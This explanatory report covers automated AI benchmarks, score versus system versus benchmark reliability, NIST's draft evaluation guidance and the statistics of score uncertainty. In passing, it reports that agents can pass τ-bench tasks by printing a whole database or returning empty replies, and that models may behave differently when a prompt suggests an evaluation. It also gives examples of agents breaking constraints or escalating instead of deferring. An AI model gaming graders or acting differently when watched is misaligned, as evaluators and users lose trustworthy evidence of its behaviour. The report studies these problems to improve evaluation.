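# Characteristics of automated AI benchmarks and whether they capture reliability

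## What an automated benchmark is and three meanings of reliability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments consult those scores when deciding what a model is fit for. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) use a definition from earlier work by Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, represents a task or ability, and gives a research community a common way to compare methods. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep most of that wording but change the ending to say that people use benchmarks to inform decisions. They point out that this change gives benchmark authors considerably more responsibility. Benchmark authors now have to consider what a buyer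 or regulator will conclude from the score.

An evaluation is automated when software or another AI model grades each output and no person judges the individual answers. This definition roughly follows the wording of *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Automation makes it cheap to run thousands of items on many models in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guideline that the US standards institute opened for comment in January 2026, recommends the method particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. However, the network warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score, which may not be the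 abilities they care about.

### One item from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from an "issue", a bug report or request that the maintainers of an open-source Python project have already dealt with. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents one of these problems, pylint-4551, in detail.

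The prompt contains the issue, in which a user complains that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignores type hints (notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds). The user gives a short example with the diagram label they want. The model also receives the project's files from before the fix. It outputs a patch, which is a change to those files.

The grader is a program that applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model can't access. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is correctly fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and is meant to catch patches that break something else. An item counts as solved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the share of items solved.

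This procedure can reject a correct patch for pylint-4551. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If a patch solves the user's problem with a differently named function, the test file crashes on import and the grader records a failure.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that must hold for a score to support a claim about ability. A model must be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and the grader must return a pass if and only if the model has completed the task. The pylint item fails the second condition. Both conditions also apply to simpler benchmarks, where less can go wrong. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the grader usually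 uses a text pattern to find the letter of the model's answer, then compares it with a key. Other benchmarks compare the final state of a database with a target state, or use a second language model to judge a free-text reply.

### The benchmark and the evaluation protocol

Two laboratories can run the same benchmark and still carry out different measurements, because the items don't specify the instructions around each question, the tools the model may use, the budget or the number of runs. These choices make up the evaluation protocol.

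Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, compared how four widely used code libraries present GPQA-Diamond questions to a model. The questions and answer options were identical, but one library added an instruction to think step by step and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0. Another added no such instruction and used a default temperature of 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test is small enough that chance could explain this spread.

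Protocol matters more for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that passes it tools and instructions. Epoch found that changing only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardware limits are also part of the protocol. After noticing that a strict memory limit can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, under six resource configurations.

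The distinction between benchmark and protocol is not always clear in practice. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble, and Epoch AI uses 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Strictly speaking, these are three benchmarks with the same name. Answer extraction is also hard to classify, because the GPQA-Diamond answer key is fixed but each evaluator tends to write its own pattern for extracting the answer. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know whether the problem set, the extraction pattern, or both differed.

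### The characteristics people list

Descriptions of benchmarks tend to draw on four families of characteristics, which concern coverage, construction, scoring and contamination.

Coverage is the range of subjects, kinds of task and difficulty levels that a benchmark's items sample, and the number of items. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, gives the example of AI models for dermatology, many of which score highly on one standard collection of skin images. When researchers tested popular models on a different benchmark that reports results by skin tone, performance fell significantly on darker skin. The original scores may still have been accurate for the images in the collection.

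Construction covers where the items came from, who wrote them and who checked them. Humanity's Last Exam is a crowdsourced set of graduate-level questions. Researchers found that about 30% of its biology and chemistry questions had wrong or unsupportable answers, which Aspen Digital attributes to the reviewing process. Items can also be flawed without containing a wrong answer. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, sympy-18199, the prompt describes a single issue, but the tests come from a change that resolved three, so models that did exactly what the prompt asked often failed on the other two.

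Scoring covers the grader and how item results are combined into a total. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In a few of its tasks, the grader only searches the agent's reply for a particular string from the database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass these tasks by printing the whole database.

Contamination means that a model's training data included benchmark items, their answers or close copies. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of one SWE-bench Verified problem, and the model reproduced details of the problem and the human fix, including the exact line numbers of the change.

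Unlike most of the other characteristics on the list, contamination depends on the particular model as well as the benchmark, so it can change when a new model appears. A description of the benchmark can instead record exposure, meaning whether the items and answers are public and how long they have been. Saturation also depends on the models. A benchmark becomes saturated when models improve until the top ones score so high that its unchanged items no longer separate them.

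### Three things that can be reliable

When people call a benchmark result reliable, they may mean the score, the AI system that produced it, or the benchmark as a guide to decisions. "Reliable" has a different accepted definition in each case.

Score reliability is how closely a score would repeat if someone made the measurement again. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly all current AI evaluations rest, usually without acknowledgement, on the oldest model in that field, classical test theory. It treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

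φ = θ + ε

The error, ε, averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. The smaller ε is compared with the real differences between the systems being tested, the more reliable the score. Epoch's spread of 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond comes largely from ε. NIST has used statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks to separate the sources of such variation.

System reliability is a property of the AI system. The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification, and NIST adopted it in its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI 100-1), which it is now revising. Under this definition, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reproduces, a reliable item does what is required of it "without failure" over a set period and in set conditions. This is stricter than a high average because it requires no failures over a stated period,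 and an ordinary benchmark score doesn't include a period. A different international standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, in the wording that the Bureau of Indian Standards cites, defines reliability as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts that it treats as separate from accuracy: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on how bad a failure can be.

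Benchmark reliability applies the engineer's definition of reliability to the test itself. McGregor and colleagues define it as a benchmark's ability to inform real-world decisions in a stated context, for a specified time and without failures. A failure is anything that could give the user faulty information for a decision. They divide benchmark reliability into comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, so a repeatable score is not enough to make a benchmark reliable. Intelligibility matters because, in their view, nobody can rely on a benchmark without understanding it, so the same benchmark could be reliable for a specialist but unreliable for a procurement officer.

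In each pair of these meanings, one kind of reliability can be present without the other. For score and system reliability, a benchmark score can be highly repeatable even when the agent is not dependable on any single task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task over repeated attempts. If both agents succeed 70% of the time, the first has p equal to 1 or 0 on every task, so its consistency is 1. If the second has p = 0.7 on every task, its consistency is only 0.16. Yet on a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, with independent attempts, the second agent's score would fall within about one percentage point of 70% in roughly 95% of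 runs.

A repeatable score can still mislead the person who acts on it. The airline part of τ-bench contains tasks that are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts them as solved if the database ends up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. The empty agent's score is highly repeatable, but a company that used only this score to choose a customer-service agent would pick it over the GPT-4o agent.

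System reliability is different from benchmark reliability, because a faulty test can make a dependable system look bad. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the other 26. The agents' predictability improved almost everywhere on those 26 tasks, most visibly in how well their stated confidence matched their success. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence is recorded as overconfident.

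### Consistent and wrong

Validity concerns what a score means. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability or property it is supposed to measure, and external validity if test results carry over to real use. The dermatology case is a failure of external validity for patients whose skin the test images did not represent. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation. Real users do not supply that cue, so test results may not carry over to them.

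The pylint item shows why reliability in the narrow sense cannot substitute for validity. A correct patch with a differently named function crashes the test file every time it is submitted, so the verdicts on that patch are perfectly consistent but wrong.

Running a benchmark more times does not correct a grader's fixed mistake. In classical test theory, the "true score" θ is the value that repeated measurements settle on, which may differ from the model's actual ability. The random error ε averages out over many runs, but the grader's mistake is already part of θ, so more runs only narrow the margin of error around the wrong value. Jo and Wilson make a related point about phrasing, model settings and context, which they think shift AI scores systematically and so do not belong in the random error.

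A completely invalid benchmark can still have score reliability, but it can't have benchmark reliability in McGregor and colleagues' sense, because a test that measures the wrong thing will eventually mislead whoever relies on it. Everyday usage conflates the two. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new set as one that "more reliably evaluates" models. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to improve validity by removing tests that rejected correct fixes and prompts that left the task unclear. They also looked for tests that failed at random depending on the operating system or Python version, and removing those makes the score more repeatable.

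At the end of 2024, SWE-bench Verified had 500 problems drawn from the public code of twelve real Python projects. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem, and hidden tests graded the solutions. A careful reader could have learned all of this without learning that the set contained flawed problems such as pylint-4551. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full 500.

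There is no reason to expect a benchmark's listed characteristics to be equally informative about all three kinds of reliability. The number of items affects how closely a score will repeat, and public answers affect the risk that a score will mislead. How an agent behaves on its fifth attempt at the same task is a property of the agent, so a description of the items doesn't cover it unless the protocol calls for a fifth attempt.

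## What evaluation standards list as the characteristics of a benchmark

Government bodies have begun to write down what evaluators should check before relying on a benchmark. Other documents build on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft that NIST released for comment on January 30, 2026. It describes voluntary practices for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. NIST based the practices on measurement research and its experience evaluating advanced models with leading US AI organisations. It calls them preliminary and asked commenters which are already best practice and which are only emerging.

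### Three stages and nine practices

The draft follows an evaluator's work through three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Box Commons, a group that argues for independent certification of AI agents, counts nine practices in all in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

In the first stage, evaluators state what they want to measure and how the measurement will be used, then choose benchmarks to match. The second stage covers the protocol, code, result tracking and debugging. In the third stage, evaluators analyse the results statistically, share details and data, and qualify their claims so that nobody reads more into a score than it supports.

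Only one of the nine, benchmark selection, is mainly about the benchmark's properties, while the rest are about how the evaluator uses it. This division fits Epoch AI's finding that changing only the scaffold can change a score.

In the draft's statistical practice, NIST names two sources of variation that add together. One is randomness in the model's output, and the other is the choice of questions, since the evaluator could have drawn a different set from the same subject. NIST also warns, in a passage Princeton University quotes in its comment, that prompt format and the task environment may shift results in ways the analysis does not account for. A confidence interval based only on the two named sources can therefore be too narrow. This part of the draft concerns score reliability, and NIST develops the statistics further in a separate report, NIST AI 800-3.

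NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The office behind the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST has started a new document series numbered SP 2400. On November 9, 2026, it reissued a report on attacks against AI systems, formerly in its AI 100 series, as draft SP 2400-102. On November 24, it released draft SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence and uplift is the improvement in what people can do when AI helps them. That draft covers a different subject from NIST AI 800-1, which was about managing misuse risk, so it is hard to guess what number 800-2 would get. In early December, the centre's news list showed no final version under any number. The list alone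 is weak evidence, but the international network's guidance of July 2026 also still linked to the January draft.

### When to use an automated benchmark at all

The draft contains a table that separates evaluations suited to automated benchmarks from those that need other methods. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's position that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well for evaluations that are subjective, dynamic or involve a human participant.

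GPQA-Diamond is close to the ideal case for an automated benchmark, because its questions have fixed answers and most of these will still be correct next year. An evaluator who wants to know whether doctors make better diagnoses with an AI assistant has to test doctors using one. Most uses of AI fall between these cases. In its outline for a proposed standard on AI testing, NIST plans to explain which objectives suit testing and which suit other methods, so it seems to regard the question as unsettled.

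A task that software can verify in principle may still have a bad verifier, as some problems in SWE-bench Verified do. The conditions Smith reports help someone decide whether automated grading is feasible, but they don't establish that a particular grader works correctly.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more worried about what happens after evaluators choose automation. It warns that they will drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score. It recommends that they make the choice to automate explicitly and ask whether it distorts what they set out to measure. If they go ahead, they should compare the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. For pylint-4551, a programmer would read some of the rejected patches.

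### Criteria for selecting a benchmark

In its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST asks evaluators to document what each candidate benchmark measures and whether that is what they want to measure or only a proxy for it, according to Smith. The draft's selection criteria also include contamination risk. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups, cites where this criterion appears in the draft.

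The network's guidance has a fuller list. It is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models and mostly use existing benchmarks. They first survey public benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in software packages such as Inspect and Moonshot. If they are testing the most advanced models, they check for saturation. They then apply the checks below to the remaining candidates. The network does not sort its checks by kind of reliability, so the last column is an interpretation.

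| Check | What evaluators should do | Reliability it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed construct | Record what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and judge that claim from its construction, validation and past use | Benchmark |
| Link to the objective | Record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome | Benchmark |
| Item format | Ask whether the format reflects the intended use | Benchmark |
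| Difficulty | Avoid items too easy or too hard to separate the models | Score and benchmark |
| Diversity | Prefer varied items, so that quirks they share have less effect | Benchmark |
| Number of items | Use power analysis to see whether there are enough | Score |
| Contamination | Consider whether models trained on the contents or format, and keep questions or answers private where possible | Benchmark |
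| Cost and practicality | Estimate labour and computing costs, and look for earlier results to compare with | None directly |

The link between the benchmark and the evaluator's objective deserves the most thought. A set of graduate-level science questions directly measures the ability to answer such questions, but it provides only related evidence about whether a model could help an attacker make a weapon. To connect the two, the network tells evaluators to draw on use cases, expert knowledge and threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker would proceed. A claim that scores predict an outcome differs from both cases, because evaluators can check it once they know the outcomes.

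Power analysis gives the number of items an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a chosen size. If two models' true scores are 70% and 75%, an evaluator needs about 1,250 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the two models' results are independent. Comparing the models item by item can reduce this number. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 items, so it is poorly suited to detecting a difference of this size.

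None of the checks concerns system reliability, which is unsurprising in a list of benchmark properties. The list also omits the answer key's error rate, which is more surprising. The network's advice on assessing benchmark quality covers diversity, number of items and contamination. The network addresses wrong answers and faulty graders only indirectly, by advising evaluators to study how a benchmark was validated and, "where possible", to inspect items by hand. An evaluator could complete the three quality checks on Humanity's Last Exam without discovering the errors in its biology and chemistry answers.

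### Settings that change the score

Both documents treat the evaluation protocol as a separate set of decisions. According to Princeton University, comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation guide those decisions in the NIST draft. Comparability means that scores for different models can be meaningfully compared. Performance optimisation means adjusting prompts and other settings to bring out a model's full capability. These two goals can conflict because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

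The network resolves part of the conflict by separating how answers are graded from how they are produced. Graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do, but should stay fixed if the aim is to see how models respond to the same prompt.

Evaluators who adjust a prompt while watching the score may end up with one that happens to suit those particular items. To avoid this, the network splits the items into three groups. Evaluators explore freely with two to five items, tune the prompts on 70–80% of the set, and produce the final score from the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at during tuning.

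This makes the score fairer but less repeatable. On GPQA-Diamond, the last group would have only about 40 to 59 questions. For a model with a true score of 70%, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full set. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning groups matters more. Even so, the precaution is hard to apply to small benchmarks.

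Another setting is how to combine several attempts at the same item. If a model succeeds on 70% of its attempts and gets five attempts per item, it would score about 99.8% under pass@5, which counts an item as solved if at least one of the five succeeds. Averaging the attempts would give 70%, and requiring all five to succeed would give about 17%. The network advises evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they want to measure and to document it. Requiring every attempt to succeed is the closest fit for system reliability, because the standard definition includes the words "without failure".

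Evaluators cannot eliminate all variation. The network notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how a provider groups requests for processing. Providers can also serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in at once) or in a compressed form that performs worse. Evaluators should therefore record the provider along with the model version, prompt and scoring settings.

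For agents, the NIST draft adds the scaffold, budgets for time, money and tokens (the units of text that models process), and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. The Box Commons calls this part of the draft thorough. According to Smith, NIST also treats internet access as an especially important choice because an agent that can search the web may find the answers there.

The network leaves agent evaluations out of its scope. It says many of its practices still apply to them, but agent reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent runs) need more attention than a general guide can give. It refers readers to the NIST draft, a protocol from the evaluation group METR, and the work of Rabanser, Zhu and their colleagues. The most explicit official list of selection checks is therefore aimed at systems that answer questions, although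 an undependable system can do more damage when it acts by itself.

### Two other official approaches

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, as the network notes in its guidance, model evaluations must have both internal and external validity and must also be reproducible. Internal validity usually means that a result comes from what is being tested and not from a fault in the set-up. Reproducibility usually means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result, which is close to score reliability. Requiring all three makes sense, because a test can be perfectly reproducible and still faulty, as the pylint test is. System reliability isn't one of the three requirements, but an evaluator could measure it and apply all three to that measurement.

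In NIST's other approach, organisations build assessments around their own objectives. In August 2026, NIST opened a 60-day comment period on NIST AI 200-2, the draft of a framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building these assessments in place of one-size-fits-all tests. McGregor and colleagues' definition of benchmark reliability similarly depends on the context of the decision.

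### Reliability as a missing objective

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University objected that the NIST draft leaves out system reliability as an objective. They pointed out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework makes "valid and reliable" the foundation for every other quality of trustworthy AI. But the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although NIST adds that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The researchers want NIST to list reliability beside capability in its guidance on defining evaluation objectives. They consider this especially important for agents because agents act autonomously, so their failures have consequences.

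They also propose adding four features to the selection criteria. A benchmark should support repeated runs of identical tasks, because a single success may be luck. It should support perturbation, which means rewording a request, changing the format of the data or making a tool fail to see whether performance holds up. It should let evaluators obtain the agent's confidence in its own work and compare it with the outcome. It should also state constraints, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, so that evaluators can count violations and judge their severity. The proposals draw on the researchers' own tests of 14 models.

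NIST's draft already covers much of this in some form. It includes the number of trials per item among its scoring settings. Its glossary defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", and the draft discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators vary a setting and see how the score changes. It also describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risk assessments. The researchers acknowledge these passages, and of their four features, they describe only confidence as absent from the draft.

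The disagreement is therefore largely about the purpose of repeated trials. In the researchers' reading, NIST presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, where more trials make the average more precise. Princeton wants to study how the trials differ.

Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, with the first always failing the same tasks and the second failing at random. If an evaluator runs each agent once on 500 tasks drawn from a larger pool, both scores have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. After five runs, the second agent's standard error falls to about 0.9, while the first agent's stays at 2 because repeating the same tasks gives the same results. The second agent's average is therefore more precise, even though nobody can trust that agent with any particular task. Five runs are enough to show this if the evaluator reports the results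 for each task as well as the average.

The draft's advice to consider publishing item-level results would partly achieve this. The researchers would also have evaluators report each task's variance across runs, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. They also recommend stating in claims whether a score is meant to support augmentation, where a person checks the work, or full automation. An agent with 90% accuracy might be suitable for augmentation but not for full automation.

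The four proposed features may not all belong in a description of a benchmark. Repetition and confidence reporting are closer to protocol settings, because an evaluator can repeat almost any benchmark if the budget allows and can often ask for the agent's confidence in the prompt. Perturbation and constraints depend more on the benchmark itself, because someone has to write rewordings that preserve a task's meaning and decide which actions are forbidden. Checking constraints also requires a record of what the agent did. If an agent refunds the right customer without verifying their identity, the final state of the database looks correct, and only the transcript shows the violation. The researchers therefore want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a precondition for evaluating agent safety.

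Cost is the obvious argument for NIST's more modest treatment of reliability. Five runs per task cost about five times as much as one, and perturbed versions add more. NIST recommends automated benchmarks partly to organisations with few resources, and it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, which could cover reliability separately. The Princeton researchers reply that reliability fits naturally within automated benchmarking, since software can repeat and reword the tasks. Their argument is stronger. An organisation that can't afford the extra runs can still follow their advice not to present a single run as proof of dependable performance.

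### Gaps that other commenters found

NFHA and its co-signatories found that the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had applied the draft to a housing case, testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure, and that a well-executed evaluation can still miss the harm that matters most. The groups ask for results broken down by protected class, benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, and monitoring after deployment. NFHA's automated scoring also missed some hallucinations and faulty prompt templates, which staff found by reading the raw data. In addition, a provider might withdraw the model acting as judge, which would break the evaluation and affect score reliability because nobody could repeat the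 measurement with the same grader.

The Box Commons notes that the draft has no guidance on when to evaluate again. Models receive updates, so a result from the day of deployment may not describe the system six months later. The group also wants NIST to distinguish behavioural safety from capability and security, and gives the example of an agent that escalates a crisis instead of deferring to a person. Its other requests concern people outside the evaluation team, such as certifiers and insurers, who may act on a score without understanding a confidence interval. McGregor and colleagues include this problem of intelligibility in benchmark reliability.

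Nobody outside NIST can easily tell how common these objections were, because NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback. The only public comments are those that commenters chose to post themselves.

### The basis for the lists

NIST and the network agree on most of what evaluators should check, but their agreement is less convincing than it would be if they had worked separately. NIST's centre founded the network, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, which introduced an earlier list of the network's practices. The July guidance also openly builds on NIST AI 800-2.

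Documents like these show which characteristics experts agree to list, but not whether checking for them helps identify misleading benchmarks. The network's guidance reports no trial of its checks. Such a trial would apply the checks to a range of benchmarks and compare the results with independent evidence of which benchmarks had misled their users. Without one, it's hard to know which checks matter most. The network says it is an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise.

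Inspecting items by hand is probably the network's best check for a faulty grader. Few benchmarks have been inspected as thoroughly as SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI's later audit showed that it still had faulty graders.

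## What measurement theory says a score's reliability depends on

Official guidance on benchmarks lists the number of items and the number of runs separately, but a single formula for the uncertainty of a score connects them. Few of the benchmark characteristics that people list appear in this formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives it for language models from standard sampling theory.

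### Two sources of variance

Miller supposes that a benchmark's items are a random draw from a super-population, an infinite and unseen collection of similar items. A model's score on item i in one run is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that item over endless runs and εᵢ is the chance deviation in this run. If the grader gives only a pass or a fail, xᵢ is the probability of a pass.

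The benchmark average can therefore move for two reasons. Another draw might have brought easier or harder items, and the variance of xᵢ from item to item (the between-item variance) measures how much this matters. The model may also pass an item in one run and fail it in the next, and the average size of that variation is the within-item variance. Running each item k times divides the within-item part by k, and averaging over n independent items divides the sum by n:

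variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / k) / n

The standard error is the square root of this, and the 95% margin of error is about two standard errors either way. This version suits someone who wants to know how the model would do on similar items outside the benchmark. For someone who cares only about these n items, no other draw is relevant, and only the within-item part remains:

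variance on the fixed benchmark = within-item variance / (k × n)

Both formulas describe score reliability.

### Two agents with the same score

The formulas quantify Princeton University's contrast between an agent with fixed failures and one with random failures. Suppose an evaluator runs each agent five times on the same 200 pass/fail items, and both average 70%. Agent A always fails the same 60 items. Agent B passes every item with probability 0.7. A pass/fail result with a 70% pass rate has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. That variance is entirely between items for Agent A and entirely between runs of the same item for Agent B.

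| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Between-item variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Within-item variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Standard error for similar unseen items | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error for these 200 items | 0 | 1.4 points |
| Chance of passing a randomly chosen item in all five runs | 70% | about 17% |

Both agents faced the same items, grader and answer key, so the benchmark's characteristics are identical in both columns. A buyer could not tell from the benchmark's documentation which of the two agents was on offer.

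After a single run, both agents would also have the same standard error, 3.2 points, because the total variance of a pass/fail result depends only on the average. Only repeated runs show how much of that variance comes from differences between items and how much from variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of real models on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Between-item noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

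Lowering the temperature to steady a score can therefore backfire. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The run-to-run noise disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs cannot reduce it.

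A common mistake is to treat 200 items with five runs each as 1,000 independent answers. That gives both agents a standard error of 1.4 points, which is correct for B but less than half the correct figure for A on unseen items. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval formula that pools runs this way, but later warn against pooling and use item averages instead.

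### More items or more runs

Most real models fall between A and B. With Miller's evenly spread pass probabilities, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. On 200 items, the standard error would be 3.5 points after one run and 2.4 after five, and more runs could never bring it below 2.0.

The same limit applies in other fields. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticised a study in which more than 250,000 people received emails from senders with only 10 different names, each associated with Black or White Americans. The large number of recipients could not make up for the small sample of names, just as repeated runs cannot make up for a small set of items.

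Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of answers, the average is most precise when the answers are spread over as many items as possible. The within-item part of the variance depends only on that total, n items × k answers per item, while the between-item part shrinks as items are added. In their example, the between-item variance is five times the within-item variance and the total is 400 answers. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items forty times each.

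Taken to its limit, this advice means one run per item, which would be a poor way to study system reliability because agents A and B look the same after one run. An evaluator who wants to measure both an agent's average score and its reliability has to give up some precision in the average.

The balance between task differences and run-to-run noise changes when the aim is to compare two models. *L2-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language education, reports that differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the total variance with 1,000 tasks and three runs each, so further runs would barely have helped. Wang found that when the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item, run-to-run noise usually makes up the larger part of the variance. These findings are compatible because the same items tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so much of the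 variation in difficulty cancels in the subtraction. For a typical pair of models on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference at about 11 points with the ordinary method. Pairing the items and averaging over many runs reduces it to 2–4 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues want evaluators to report the intraclass correlation, which is the between-item variance as a share of the total variance. It is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, and they measured values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. When two agents have equal accuracy on the same items, a higher value indicates the more consistent agent. But an accuracy gain can be trustworthy even if the correlation doesn't rise, although Mustahsan and colleagues argue otherwise. An agent that passes each item with probability 0.99 has a correlation of 0, the same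 as agent B, yet it would pass about 95% of items in all five runs, compared with 70% for agent A.

### Related items and small samples

The n in the formula counts independent items, which can be far fewer than the benchmark contains. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real model results, the standard error was about three times as large as when every question was treated as independent. DROP was therefore only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. The same correction nearly doubled the standard error for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

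The usual 95% margin also depends on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items rarely meet the theorem's conditions. They found that bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, also performed poorly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical methods.

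The problem is clearest for scores near 100%. If a model passes all 50 items of a benchmark, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true pass rate of 95% would get a perfect score about one time in thirteen. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation for 200 independent items and a 70% pass rate, so this objection matters more for small, specialised or nearly saturated benchmarks than for the two agents above.

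### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names the two quantities that the formulas describe. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. One published percentage can estimate both, but the margins of error differ. For agent A, benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, while generalized accuracy is 70%, give or take about 6 points.

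Whether to use benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy depends on the decision. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. The aim is to know those particular questions, so benchmark accuracy is enough. A company choosing a coding agent cares about bugs that nobody has reported yet, so it needs generalized accuracy.

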